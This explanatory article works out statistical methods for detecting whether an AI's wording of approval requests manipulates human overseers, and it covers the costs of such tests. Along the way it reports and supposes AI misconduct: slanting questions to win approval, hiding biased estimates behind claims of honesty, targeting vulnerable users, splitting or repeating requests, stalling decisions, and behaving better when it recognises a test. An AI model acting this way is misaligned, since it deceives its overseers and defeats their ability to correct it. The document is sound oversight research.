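*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) derives this formula for a broader family of tests that compare a real result with reshuffled versions of it. The 1 in the numerator counts the AI's own wording. Even if the AI's wording gets the highest approval, reaching the 5% level requires at least 20 versions, so the tester needs at least 19 references. This is for a one-sided test, which detects only unusually high approval. A two-sided test, which also detects unusually low approval, needs at least 39 references.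 With the four writers in the server-log example, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.2.

The ranking test doesn't require an estimate of the wording spread or an assumption that approval rates follow a bell curve, but it ignores the size of the gap between wordings. The AI's wording gets the same p-value whether it beats the best reference by half a point or by 30 points. A single persuasive reference can also weaken the result. If wordings follow the pattern in the worked example, there is about a 20% chance that at least one of 20 references will reach 74%, which would raise the p-value to at least 2/21, or 0.095.

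Each wording should go to the same number of people. A wording that only 20 people have seen can easily come top by luck.

### Flipping signs across several requests

Because an AI that asks for approval will usually ask many questions, the tester can find out whether its *way of writing* tends to win approval, even if no single question has enough references for a firm result. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) proposes a permutation test that suits this purpose. Helm and Priebe designed it for market research, in which each of two messages appears in several paraphrases, but it works equally well on pairs of one AI wording and one reference wording.

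Suppose an AI has made eight requests and an independent writer has written a question for each from the same facts. Different people answer each version, with these invented results:

| Request | AI's wording | Reference wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old server logs | 67% | 53% | +14 |
| Give a contractor access | 49% | 36% | +13 |
| Email all customers | 58% | 47% | +11 |
| Refund a late order | 81% | 72% | +9 |
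| Close inactive accounts | 52% | 44% | +8 |
| Move a database overnight | 70% | 64% | +6 |
| Book a non-refundable flight | 63% | 61% | +2 |
| Renew a software licence | 74% | 77% | −3 |

The test then has four steps:

1. Average the gaps, which gives 7.5 points.
2. Assume that it makes no difference who wrote the question. In each pair, the two approval rates could then just as easily have belonged to the opposite writers, which would reverse the sign of the gap. The +14 for the server logs could equally have been −14.
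3. Calculate the average gap for every combination of signs. Eight pairs give $2^8=256$ combinations, including the real one.
4. Count the combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Their share of the total is the p-value.

Six of the 256 combinations qualify. One is the real combination, another makes all eight gaps positive, and a third makes only the flight's gap negative. The other three are the same combinations with every sign reversed. The p-value is therefore 6/256, or 0.023. This suggests that the AI's wordings tend to get more approval than the references, but whether a 7.5-point difference indicates manipulation is a separate question.

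The test works because each pair counts once, however many people answered it. Pairing one AI wording with each of 20 references and flipping the signs of the 20 gaps would be a mistake, because every gap would contain the same AI approval rate. If that wording happened to be persuasive, nearly all the gaps would be positive and the p-value could be as small as two in a million.

Economists already use the same method, since they often have a few groups of related observations, such as villages or schools. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, make one estimate for each group and flip the signs of the estimates. They explain that many common methods are unreliable with fewer than about forty groups, but the sign-flip test can work with as few as five.

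With 20 pairs there are more than a million combinations, so software usually uses a random selection. Cai and colleagues say the selection must include the real, unflipped combination. Helm and Priebe's procedure leaves it out, which is a common error according to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016). With 1,000 random combinations, the omission lowers the p-value by only about 0.001, but it can produce an impossible p-value of zero.

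### False alarms with simulated shoppers

Helm and Priebe tested their method on simulated respondents, which were language models prompted to answer as people would. They invented 100 shoppers, each with an age, sex, occupation, income and marital status, and had ten models from the Mistral-3 and Qwen-3 families play every shopper. Each simulated shopper read a remark from a customer, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", was asked whether they would be interested in the product, and answered yes or no. The researchers used 50 paraphrases of the remark about sneakers and 25 of a similar one about boots, and asked each question 20 times, which gave 1.5 million answers.

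To measure false alarms, they split the sneaker paraphrases into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set. Both sets were about sneakers, so they counted every significant result as a false alarm. One standard method they tried was the sign test, which counts how many shoppers said yes more often to the first set and treats each shopper as an independent coin toss.

With 50 shoppers, the sign test should have raised false alarms in about 5% of samples, but it raised them in 31% to 72%, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and repeats. This range excludes one small model that answered yes to everything, so the test never raised a false alarm for it. The permutation test raised false alarms in 2% to 8% of the same samples.

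The sign test fails because the shoppers are not independent. If one set happens to contain more persuasive paraphrases, it persuades most shoppers at once, and their agreement looks like strong evidence of a preference. Adding shoppers makes this worse. With ten shoppers, the sign test's false-alarm rate was never above 32%.

Helm and Priebe's model resembles the log-odds model above, except that it divides the effect of a paraphrase into a part that all shoppers share and a part specific to each shopper. Helm and Priebe estimate that the shared part's fraction of the variance, $\rho$, ranges from 0.09 to 0.48 for the nine models that did not always say yes. If $\rho$ were zero, a paraphrase would raise some shoppers' odds of saying yes and lower others' at random, and the sign test would be valid.

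Their printed equations contain a slip, however. They give both paraphrases in a pair, one for each message, the same effect. That effect would cancel out when the tester subtracts one approval rate from the other, so the sign test would work correctly. The false alarms make sense only if each paraphrase has its own effect, as the paraphrases in the experiment surely did.

The false-alarm rates may also be high because some paraphrases changed the meaning. The sneakers became "running shoes" in one version and "comfortable athletic shoes" in another, and a retired shopper might well want one and not the other. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and checked them.

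### Why more wordings beat more repeats

Suppose a tester averages the approval rates of $M$ wordings, each with $n$ answers. If $\sigma_w$ is the wording spread and $p$ the typical approval rate, the average has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{M}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Mn}$$

Collecting more answers per wording shrinks only the sampling noise in the second term, while adding wordings shrinks both terms. So if the total number of answers, $Mn$, is fixed, the tester does better to spread them over more wordings.

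Helm and Priebe's results fit this pattern. They tested whether 50 simulated shoppers preferred sneakers or boots, using 100 answers per shopper for each product. They divided the answers either into 5 paraphrases with 20 repeats each or into 20 paraphrases with 5 repeats each:

| Model | Preference detected with 5 paraphrases, 20 repeats | Preference detected with 20 paraphrases, 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|
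| Mistral 3B | 11% | 35% |
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B | 29% | 90% |

By contrast, raising the number of repeats from 5 to 20 with only five paraphrases made almost no difference. For Mistral 14B, the detection rate stayed at 49%. A few models barely benefited from extra paraphrases, mainly small ones that said yes to nearly everything. Helm and Priebe also simulated eight ways of dividing a fixed number of answers among paraphrases, shoppers and repeats. Using ten times as many paraphrases as shoppers or repeats worked best in almost every setting.

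### When there are too few pairs

Helm and Priebe claim that for any fixed number of paraphrases, the power of their test tends to 1 as the number of respondents grows. This cannot be true of the exact two-sided test. Five pairs give 32 combinations of signs, and reversing every sign in the real combination gives a result equally far from zero. At least two combinations therefore count towards the p-value, so it can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. With a single pair, it is always 1. A test with five pairs therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level, however many people answer each wording and however large the gaps are.

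| Pairs | Combinations | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |

The proof wrongly assumes that the threshold for significance ends up smaller than the real effect. With five pairs or fewer, the observed gap can never exceed the threshold at the 5% level, and the two are equal whenever all the gaps point the same way. Cai and colleagues give six as the minimum number of groups for a useful two-sided test at the 5% level. A tester who decides in advance to look only for wordings that raise approval can use five, since the lowest one-sided p-value is then 1/32, or 0.031.

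Helm and Priebe's significant results with five paraphrases, including the 67% for Qwen 14B, are therefore puzzling. Their software drew the flips at random, so it would sometimes have estimated a true p-value of 0.0625 as 0.05 or less. But with 1,000 flips this would happen only about 6% of the time, and a rate of 67% would require about 20 flips or fewer. The software probably didn't follow the printed procedure, so the five-paraphrase column above is doubtful. More paraphrases would still be better, because an exact test would detect nothing with five pairs.

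With six or more pairs, a significant result is possible, but not guaranteed even with unlimited respondents. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) points out that when the number of groups is fixed, the distribution of results from flipping signs may not converge, however much data each group contains. Suppose an AI's wordings add 6 points to approval on average, and the spread is 4 points among both the AI's wordings and the references. With six pairs, a two-sided test at the 5% level detects this difference only if all six gaps have the same sign, which would happen only about 39% of the time even with unlimited respondents. With twenty pairs, the test would detect it about 99% of the time.

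### From simulated shoppers to people

The permutation test needs only one gap for each pair, so it works whether the answers come from people or from language models. Wordings should be treated as a sample in both cases, for the same reason. Pooling everyone who saw any AI wording and comparing them with everyone who saw any reference would repeat the sign test's mistake, because people who read the same sentence are affected by the same slant.

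A language model can answer the same question 20 times without remembering its earlier answers, but an overseer who has already approved the deletion will probably approve it again. Getting more answers per wording in a test with people therefore requires asking more people.

The false-alarm rates probably don't carry over either. In Helm and Priebe's estimates, the standard deviation of the shared wording effect ranges from about 0.3 to 1.6 in log-odds, depending on the model. A wording one standard deviation more persuasive than average would raise approval from 50% to about 57% with the least sensitive model and to about 83% with the most sensitive. The 4-point spread in the worked example, which was an invented figure, is only about 0.17 in log-odds. The true spread for approval questions is unknown without a full test on human overseers. The models are a poor guide to it because they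 disagreed even on whether the shoppers preferred sneakers or boots.

If the spread between wordings is as small as 4 points when people answer, extra wordings help less than they did with the simulated shoppers. With 1,600 people divided among eight pairs of questions, 100 per wording, and about 60% approving, the average gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Dividing the same people among 16 pairs lowers it only to 2.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from having few people per wording. With 16,000 people, going from eight to 16 pairs would lower the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6, a reduction of about a quarter.

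## What size of wording effect signals manipulation?

In the example with twenty reference wordings, the AI's question got 12 percentage points more approval than the average reference and only just stood out from the good-faith wordings. A company that runs such tests has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, but no fixed number of points suits every question because the effect of innocent wording differences varies so much. The company could instead measure the gap relative to the spread among reference wordings, check whether the majority changes sides, or look for a consistent lean across hundreds of questions. The last option gives the best evidence about an AI, but it can't identify which questions are at fault.

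### Fixed tolerances

If the company tolerated gaps of up to 10 points, it would flag innocent wordings such as Rugg's "forbid" and "allow" questions, which differed by 16 points although nobody was trying to manipulate anyone. It would also miss slanted questions about actions that nearly everyone already approves of, because approval has little room to rise.

The gap also depends on what the tester compares the AI with. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to argue for one side. Others read static cards that also favoured one side. On investments, the AI was much more persuasive than the cards. On supplements, one version of the AI was less likely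 than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. The researchers suggest that the supplement cards may have been unusually persuasive because they were written as reviews from a focus group.

Consumer lawyers have a similar problem with dark patterns, which are website designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019), a draft paper by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, proposes a threshold that takes the baseline into account. Courts would presume that a design is unfair or deceptive if it more than doubles the share of people who consent. Let $r_0$ be the share who consent under a neutral design and $r_1$ the share under the design in question. If the design puts nobody off, the fraction of consenters who agreed because of it is

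$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

This fraction is more than one half exactly when $r_1$ is more than twice $r_0$. Each person who agreed is then more likely than not to have done so because of the design, and "more likely than not" is a common standard of proof in civil lawsuits. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's own experiment, 11% of people accepted a data protection plan under a plain design, 26% under a mild dark pattern and 42% under an aggressive one, according to Strahilevitz's 2022 slides for California's privacy agency, the CPPA. The fraction is 58% for the mild design and 74% for the aggressive one, so both break the rule.

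The AI's leading question about the server logs raised approval from 51% to 67%, so the fraction is only 24%. No wording of that question could break the rule, since doubling 51% gives more than 100%. Luguri and Strahilevitz acknowledge that their threshold works well when 10% or 20% of people would consent anyway but lets too much manipulation through when 40% to 50% would. For those cases they would add other evidence, such as the designer's intent and the harm done. An AI probably asks mostly about actions that overseers are fairly likely to approve, so its questions would nearly always need that other evidence.

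### Distance from the good-faith wordings

Dividing the gap by the wording spread adjusts the threshold to each question. A 12-point gap is three times the spread when good-faith wordings vary by 4 points, but smaller than the spread when they vary by 14.

This criterion is most lenient where overseers are easiest to lead. Results probably vary most across good-faith wordings when people have no settled view, and an AI could then add 15 points to approval without standing out. But where results vary by only 1 point, a harmless phrase that shifts approval by 4 points would look extreme.

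An AI can also gain approval without writing anything unusual. Suppose it drafts 20 ordinary wordings, correctly predicts which will be the most persuasive, and uses that one. On average, the best of 20 is 1.87 spreads above the mean, or about 7.5 points if the spread is 4. Even with unlimited respondents, a tester who flags gaps of more than two spreads would miss about 63% of these questions. A good-faith writer could have produced any of these wordings, but the AI chose them for their effect.

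### Flipped majorities

The company might care only about wording effects that change its decision. The leading question about the server logs got 67% approval, and the references averaged 51%. If the deletion needs only a simple majority, it is approved either way, so the 16-point effect would not count. If it needs a two-thirds majority, the effect would count, because the AI's wording just reaches that threshold and every reference falls short.

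Whether a wording effect flips the majority depends on how close the vote was. A 2-point effect flips it if approval rises from 49% to 51%, but a 30-point effect that raises approval from 60% to 90% does not. Yet an AI at work usually asks one overseer, and the 30-point effect makes that person 50% more likely to say yes.

Majorities also flip by chance. If true approval is 50% under both wordings and 100 people answer each, the two groups' majorities will disagree more than 40% of the time. The criterion is more useful for deciding how to handle a flagged question than for choosing which questions to flag.

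### The average lean

If an AI often asks for approval and has left a record of hundreds of questions, the tester can take a random sample of them, have independent writers produce a reference wording for each, and measure the gap in approval between the two versions. Before collecting answers, the tester notes which answer benefits the AI, and counts a gap as positive if the AI's wording draws more of that answer than the reference wording does. The beneficial answer is usually yes, but it is presumably no when the AI has to ask whether an auditor should review its work. The average of these gaps is the AI's average lean.

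Suppose the tester samples 400 questions and has 20 people answer each wording. Approval is about 62% and the wording spread is 4 points. Both wordings of a question contribute sampling noise and wording spread, so the gap on one question has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2\times\frac{0.62\times0.38}{20}+2\times0.04^2}\approx0.164$$

or about 16 points. Averaging 400 gaps divides this by $\sqrt{400}=20$, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. An average lean of 3 points then has a $z$ of about 3.7, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tests. No single question would reveal a lean that small, since one question alone would need a gap of about 32 points to be significant.

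The test needs 16,000 answers, which is expensive. If the same number of answers were spread over only 40 questions, the standard error would be about 1.2 points and $z$ would fall to 2.5. The full test also detects the AI that picks the best of 20 drafts, because its lean of 7.5 points would be about nine standard errors from zero.

Such a sensitive test also picks up the habits of the reference writers. If the writers are cautious and their phrasing lowers approval by 3 points, an even-handed AI will appear to lean by 3 points, and adding questions will make the mistake look more certain. The tester therefore needs many writers. Suppose writers' personal habits have a standard deviation of 2 points. If one person writes all 400 references, the standard error is about 2.2 points and a 3-point lean isn't significant. If 20 people write 20 references each, the standard error is about 0.9 points.

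The tester can avoid this problem by using the AI as its own control. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a language model's values affect its answers by changing who gains from the answer. In one task, the model had to estimate as accurately as possible the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold or, in another version, below it. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 gradually lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

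Betley and colleagues also had a user ask how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. Many of the biases across their tasks were small and could not be detected from a single answer, so they compared the distributions of answers from many runs.

A tester could do the same with approval questions. The tester would give the AI the same facts about the server logs twice but change its instructions, so that deleting the logs completes its task in one case and keeping them does in the other. Both questions would offer overseers the same choice between deleting and keeping the logs. Any slant that the AI gives all its questions would cancel out, and the tester would need no reference writers. A remaining gap in the answers would show that the AI's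 wording depends on what benefits it. The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret. Betley and colleagues point out that a model may show no bias because it keeps its values out of its answers or because it doesn't prefer either outcome.

An average can also hide a few badly slanted questions. If an AI slants 4 of its 400 questions by 40 points each and writes the others fairly, its average lean is 0.4 points, or half a standard error. Those four might be the ones with the most at stake, so the tester should also examine high-stakes questions separately, with more people per wording.

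### Why most flags may be false alarms

To act on individual questions, the company still has to flag them one at a time, and if manipulation is rare, most flags will be wrong. Suppose 1% of an AI's questions are manipulative. The test flags 80% of those and also flags 5% of the others by mistake. Out of 10,000 questions, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
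| Manipulative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written in good faith | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged questions, or about 14%, are manipulative. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more manipulative questions. If the tester cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, nearly half of the flagged questions will be manipulative, but the test will detect only about 46% of all manipulative questions.

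Retesting the flagged questions with new people and new reference wordings helps less than an independent test would, because the AI's wording stays the same. A good-faith wording that happened to be very persuasive the first time will be persuasive again. With 200 people per wording and a 4-point spread, roughly 28% of false alarms would recur, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. Only about a third of the questions flagged twice would be manipulative, compared with 72%. Most of the rest would still be leading by accident, so the company might want to reword them anyway.

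Flags are more reliable when manipulation is common. If 20% of the questions were manipulative, 80% of the flags would be right. It makes sense to run the average-lean test first, because if the AI's questions clearly lean towards the answers it benefits from, a flagged question is more likely to be manipulative.

### What counts as manipulation

These calculations assume that some questions are manipulative and others merely persuasive, but researchers don't agree on the difference. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and two colleagues find that definitions of manipulation depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

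An AI whose training rewards influencing people has an incentive to do so but may never learn to act on it, so Carroll and his co-authors also discuss intent. They say an AI intends a behaviour if we can understand the AI as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. This excludes an AI that hits on a persuasive phrase by accident. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, and the law doesn't always require it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could attribute to an AI the intent of its designers, its users or the product itself, or ask whether its effects were foreseeable, as in negligence cases. Under the foreseeability standard, a company that has measured a 3-point lean and keeps using the AI would find it hard to claim ignorance.

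Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. Carroll and his co-authors think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, an influence that people notice is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, since a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening. For example, an AI might openly try to make someone feel guilty by adding "I spent all night preparing this" to its request.

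Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its method, as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. On this view, the method is harmful in itself, even when it fails, while harm to the person's interests depends on what happens afterwards. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Wording that raises approval for deleting old logs by a few points would almost certainly not meet this higher bar.

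A wording effect alone doesn't establish any of the four elements:

| Element | What a wording effect leaves open | What further evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Whether approvals ever increased the AI's reward | Training records that show a reward for approvals |
| Intent | Whether the wording was a plan, a habit or an accident | Wording that changes when the AI's benefit changes, or drafts in which the AI weighs which version will win |
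| Covertness | Whether overseers noticed the slant | An effect that shrinks when overseers learn about the slant |
| Harm | Whether the extra approvals were bad decisions | Overseers who regret approving, or actions that turn out badly |

The AI's written reasoning can show intent but can't rule it out. Betley and colleagues found that Qwen models often wrote about aiming for the estimate that would help the good cause, while Claude models wrote that they were unbiased even as their estimates moved. Changing who benefits is a better test because it doesn't rely on the AI's description of its own reasoning.

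An experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to test whether a wording effect is covert. In it, 488 people sought advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without it. A tester could similarly show some overseers the AI's question with a note that "just twice" and "tidy them away" favour deletion. If the 16-point effect mostly disappears for them, it probably depended on overseers not noticing the slant.

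However, the interface also made people see the model as less ethical and less reliable, so some of the reduction may come from general distrust. The tester can check this by attaching a similar warning to one of the reference wordings. If approval falls just as much there, the warning lowers approval regardless of the wording.

What overseers do after approving can help show whether the AI's wording caused harm. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* describes an American court case that relied on similar evidence. A company mailed out cheques with fine print saying that anyone who cashed one would be signed up for a monthly internet service. Hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses cashed them, but fewer than 1% ever used the service, which the court took as strong evidence that most hadn't realised what they were buying. Similarly, if overseers who approved under the AI's wording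 try to reverse their decisions more often than those who approved under a reference wording, the extra approvals under the AI's wording were probably mistakes.

A small wording effect doesn't prove that the AI's methods were honest, either. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on public policy, some participants talked to an AI instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while others talked to an AI with the same kind of hidden goal but no such instructions. The first AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%, yet there was no significant difference in how many people they influenced. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with *less* change in people's beliefs. An AI can evidently try to manipulate people and fail, and a test that measures only people's answers would not detect the attempt.

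### What a small effect leaves open

An AI can also manipulate people without producing a wording effect, most simply by leaving a fact out of every version. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, both the AI and the control cards gave one-sided information. Comparing them showed how much more persuasive the AI was, but not how far both had moved people from the view they would have formed with all the facts. The AI doesn't have to lie, either. Carroll and his co-authors point out that someone can discourage a traveller from boarding a plane by mentioning real plane crashes. A tester who suspects an omission can add the missing fact to another version, and a large drop in approval would show that the fact mattered.

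The AI may also choose which questions to ask and in what order. It could split the deletion of a year's logs into twelve small requests, or ask about storage costs just before asking about the logs. Question order made a large difference in the survey on press freedom, but no recent experiment seems to have let an AI order its own approval questions. The AI could also repeat a request. If each request has an independent 20% chance of approval, five of them have a 67% chance of getting at least one yes, even if every request is worded neutrally. To detect these tactics, the tester has to compare the AI's whole sequence with a single question about the complete action.

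Wording that targets one person is harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training a language model on feedback in an artificial therapy setting, where only 2% of users would reward harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their earlier conversations and behaved harmfully only with them. If an AI's wording raised approval by 50 points among 2% of overseers and had no effect on the rest, average approval would rise by only 1 point.

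Even a standard wording can affect some people much more than others. In the experiment with the data protection plan, education did not significantly affect who accepted under the plain design, but less educated people were more likely to accept under the dark patterns. The tester should therefore try each question on people similar to the overseer who received it, and compare how the AI words similar requests to different overseers.

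Finally, the AI may write fairer questions when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models in the study, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is less clear whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, and another in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested.

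Wording tests have an advantage because the tester can use questions the AI has already asked in its normal work. The AI wrote them for a real overseer and can't change them later. But the test that changes who benefits requires new prompts, which the AI might recognise as artificial.

### Handling a flagged question

Since most flags may be false alarms, the tester shouldn't have to prove manipulation before responding to one. The easiest response is to replace the AI's wording with a reference wording and ask again. The tester should draw the replacement at random, because choosing it by hand would let the tester steer the answer. A different overseer should answer it, since someone who has read the AI's version may still be influenced by it. Adding a correction to the AI's question is probably not enough. Under American consumer law, the overall impression a message leaves determines whether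 it is misleading, so a company can't make misleading statements and then bury the corrections in a later message.

If a group makes the decision, the company can show each member a randomly chosen reference wording and average the results. The four reference wordings of the server-log question average 51% approval. Including the AI's own version would raise the average to 54%, so a slanted question would still gain a little approval. For the same reason, approvals obtained with flagged wordings should not count as rewards in the AI's training.

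Averaging makes less sense when good-faith wordings produce widely different results, because the average then depends on which writers the tester hired. In that case, the company should delay the decision until overseers have learned more about the action or discussed it, especially if the action is irreversible. If the action is reversible, letting the approval stand provisionally may be enough. Luguri and Strahilevitz argue that consumers should be able to cancel agreements they made because of dark patterns, and an overseer could have the same right to withdraw an approval, though withdrawal would not help after an irreversible action such as deleting the only copy of the logs.

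Withholding a decision can also benefit the AI. If it would rather keep the logs, it could delay the decision by writing a question that is sure to fail the test. Someone other than the AI should therefore set a deadline for the decision and choose what happens until then.

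## How much does testing cost with real overseers?

To compare two wordings of the server-log question, a tester needs about 200 people to detect a 20-point wording effect and more than 3,000 to detect a 5-point one. At current pay rates, their answers cost between \$60 and \$3,400. Finding suitable overseers is often a bigger problem than paying them. Many approval questions have a single overseer, whose answer to a second wording may be influenced by having read the first, and people who supervise AI agents already get so many requests that they stop reading them carefully.

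### From answers to dollars

Suppose the tester shows each of two wordings to $n$ people and about half of them approve. The gap between the two approval rates then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times0.5\times0.5/n}$, or $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, chance would push half of all tests below the threshold. To give the test 80% power, the true gap $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

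$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{0.5\times2.80^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of people.

A minute per answer is a generous allowance that leaves time for instructions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, and the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information the interface showed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Those who had to decide on all 18 of its actions took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action.

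Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants in online studies at least \$12 an hour. Prolific recruits the participants and charges companies a further 42.857%, which brings the price to \$17.14 an hour. Specialists cost almost four times as much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median hourly pay in the United States in 2025 at \$62.11 for information security analysts (*Information Security Analysts*) and \$64.44 for software developers and testers (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*). The table uses the developers' rate for specialists.

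| True gap | People per wording | Total time at a minute each | Cost with crowd workers | Cost with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 3.3 hours | \$56 | \$210 |
| 10 points | 392 | 13 hours | \$220 | \$840 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 52 hours | \$900 | \$3,400 |

These prices are optimistic because few people will take part for one minute's pay. Yan paid each participant \$10 for a session of about 11 minutes, or roughly \$55 an hour. At \$10 each, the 784 people in the middle row would cost \$7,840, unless they answered other questions in the same session. The specialists' wages also leave out their employer's other costs and the value of the work they would otherwise be doing.

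The table covers only the comparison of two particular wordings. To find out whether a gap is unusual among good-faith wordings, the tester needs to try more wordings, because asking more people about the same two wouldn't show this.

### One grave decision or four hundred routine ones

In the earlier test, 200 people saw each of 21 wordings, one from an AI and 20 references. The test of an AI's average lean used 400 questions, with 20 people for each of two wordings.

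| | One question, 21 wordings | 400 questions, 2 wordings each |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 4,200 | 16,000 |
| Time at a minute each | 70 hours | 267 hours |
| Cost with crowd workers | \$1,200 | \$4,600 |
| Cost with specialists | \$4,500 | \$17,200 |
| Specialist cost per question | \$4,500 | \$43 |
| Reference wordings to write | 20 | 400 |
| Fewest people who could do it | 4,200 | 40 |

The 21-wording test suits a single serious decision, such as whether to delete the only copy of the company's logs. It tests the exact question the overseer will answer, and its \$4,500 cost is small if a wrong approval would cost millions. But the AI has to wait for the result before acting. The average-lean test suits an audit of a system that constantly asks for approval. It can't show whether any one question is leading, but it can be run after the AI has acted, and it costs about a hundredth as much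 per question.

Writing the references adds more to the cost of an audit than to the cost of a single decision. If a specialist takes ten minutes to write each one, 20 references cost about \$215 and 400 cost about \$4,300, which nearly doubles the price of an audit that uses crowd workers.

The last row of the table probably shows the biggest practical difference. Reading one version of the server-log question affects how a person reads the next, so the 21-wording test needs 4,200 different people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 192,900 information security analysts in the United States in 2025, so a tester who wanted only analysts would have to recruit about one in 46 of them. Using language models instead would cost far less, but it would only work if their answers resemble people's.

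Most of those 4,000 answers to the reference wordings are for measuring the wording spread. If the company already knows from tests of similar questions that the spread is about 4 points, ten people per reference are enough. With 200 people for the AI's wording and 200 for the references, the test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 18 points, compared with 15 points for the full test. Those 400 answers take under seven hours and cost about \$430 with specialists. But the tester couldn't check the assumed spread with only ten people per reference, because chance alone would make the references' approval rates vary by about 15 points.

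The average-lean test can use each person more than once because they see a different question each time. In principle, 40 people could each answer one version of all 400 questions, but that would take each of them almost seven hours. The tester could instead recruit 400 people and give each a random 40 of the questions. Statisticians call this planned missing data. The gaps don't bias the results because they are random. If people chose which questions to skip, the answers might come mostly from those with strong views.

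*Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022) simulates experiments in which each participant rates only some of the stimuli. Two common estimation methods stayed reliable, with adequate power, even when a substantial part of the data was missing by design. The reason for using this design also applies to wording tests, since small effects may take more than 100 stimuli to detect and people who rate them all become tired or distracted. In a wording test, each person should get 20 questions in the AI's wording and 20 in a reference wording, so that a general habit of saying yes raises both approval rates equally.

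### Stopping early and testing at random

A tester who finds a 30-point gap halfway through has little reason to collect the rest of the data. But each extra look at the results raises the chance of finding a significant difference when the wording has no effect. Two looks at the 5% level raise this false-alarm rate to about 8%, and five looks raise it to about 14%.

The tester can keep repeated looks at the data from raising the false-alarm rate by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each. With two looks, one halfway and one at the end, requiring a p-value below 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the tester may need up to 435 people per wording, compared with 392 for a test with one look.

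If the true gap is 16 points, as in the server-log example, the test has about a 90% chance of stopping halfway and uses about 240 people per wording on average. If there is no gap, it nearly always runs to the end and uses about 430. Early stopping therefore shrinks the sample most when the AI's wording is badly slanted, which is also when the company most needs a quick answer. But a test is more likely to stop early when chance has enlarged the measured gap, so tests that do stop early tend to overstate it, and the tester shouldn't rely on the exact figure.

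For a system that asks thousands of questions, the biggest time saving comes from leaving most of them untested. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 requests a year. Collecting forty answers to each would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of one person's full-time work. Testing a random 400 of them gives the average lean with a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the estimate would be almost as precise if the AI had made a million requests. The choice must be random because an AI that could predict which requests will be tested could use slanted wordings only in the others.

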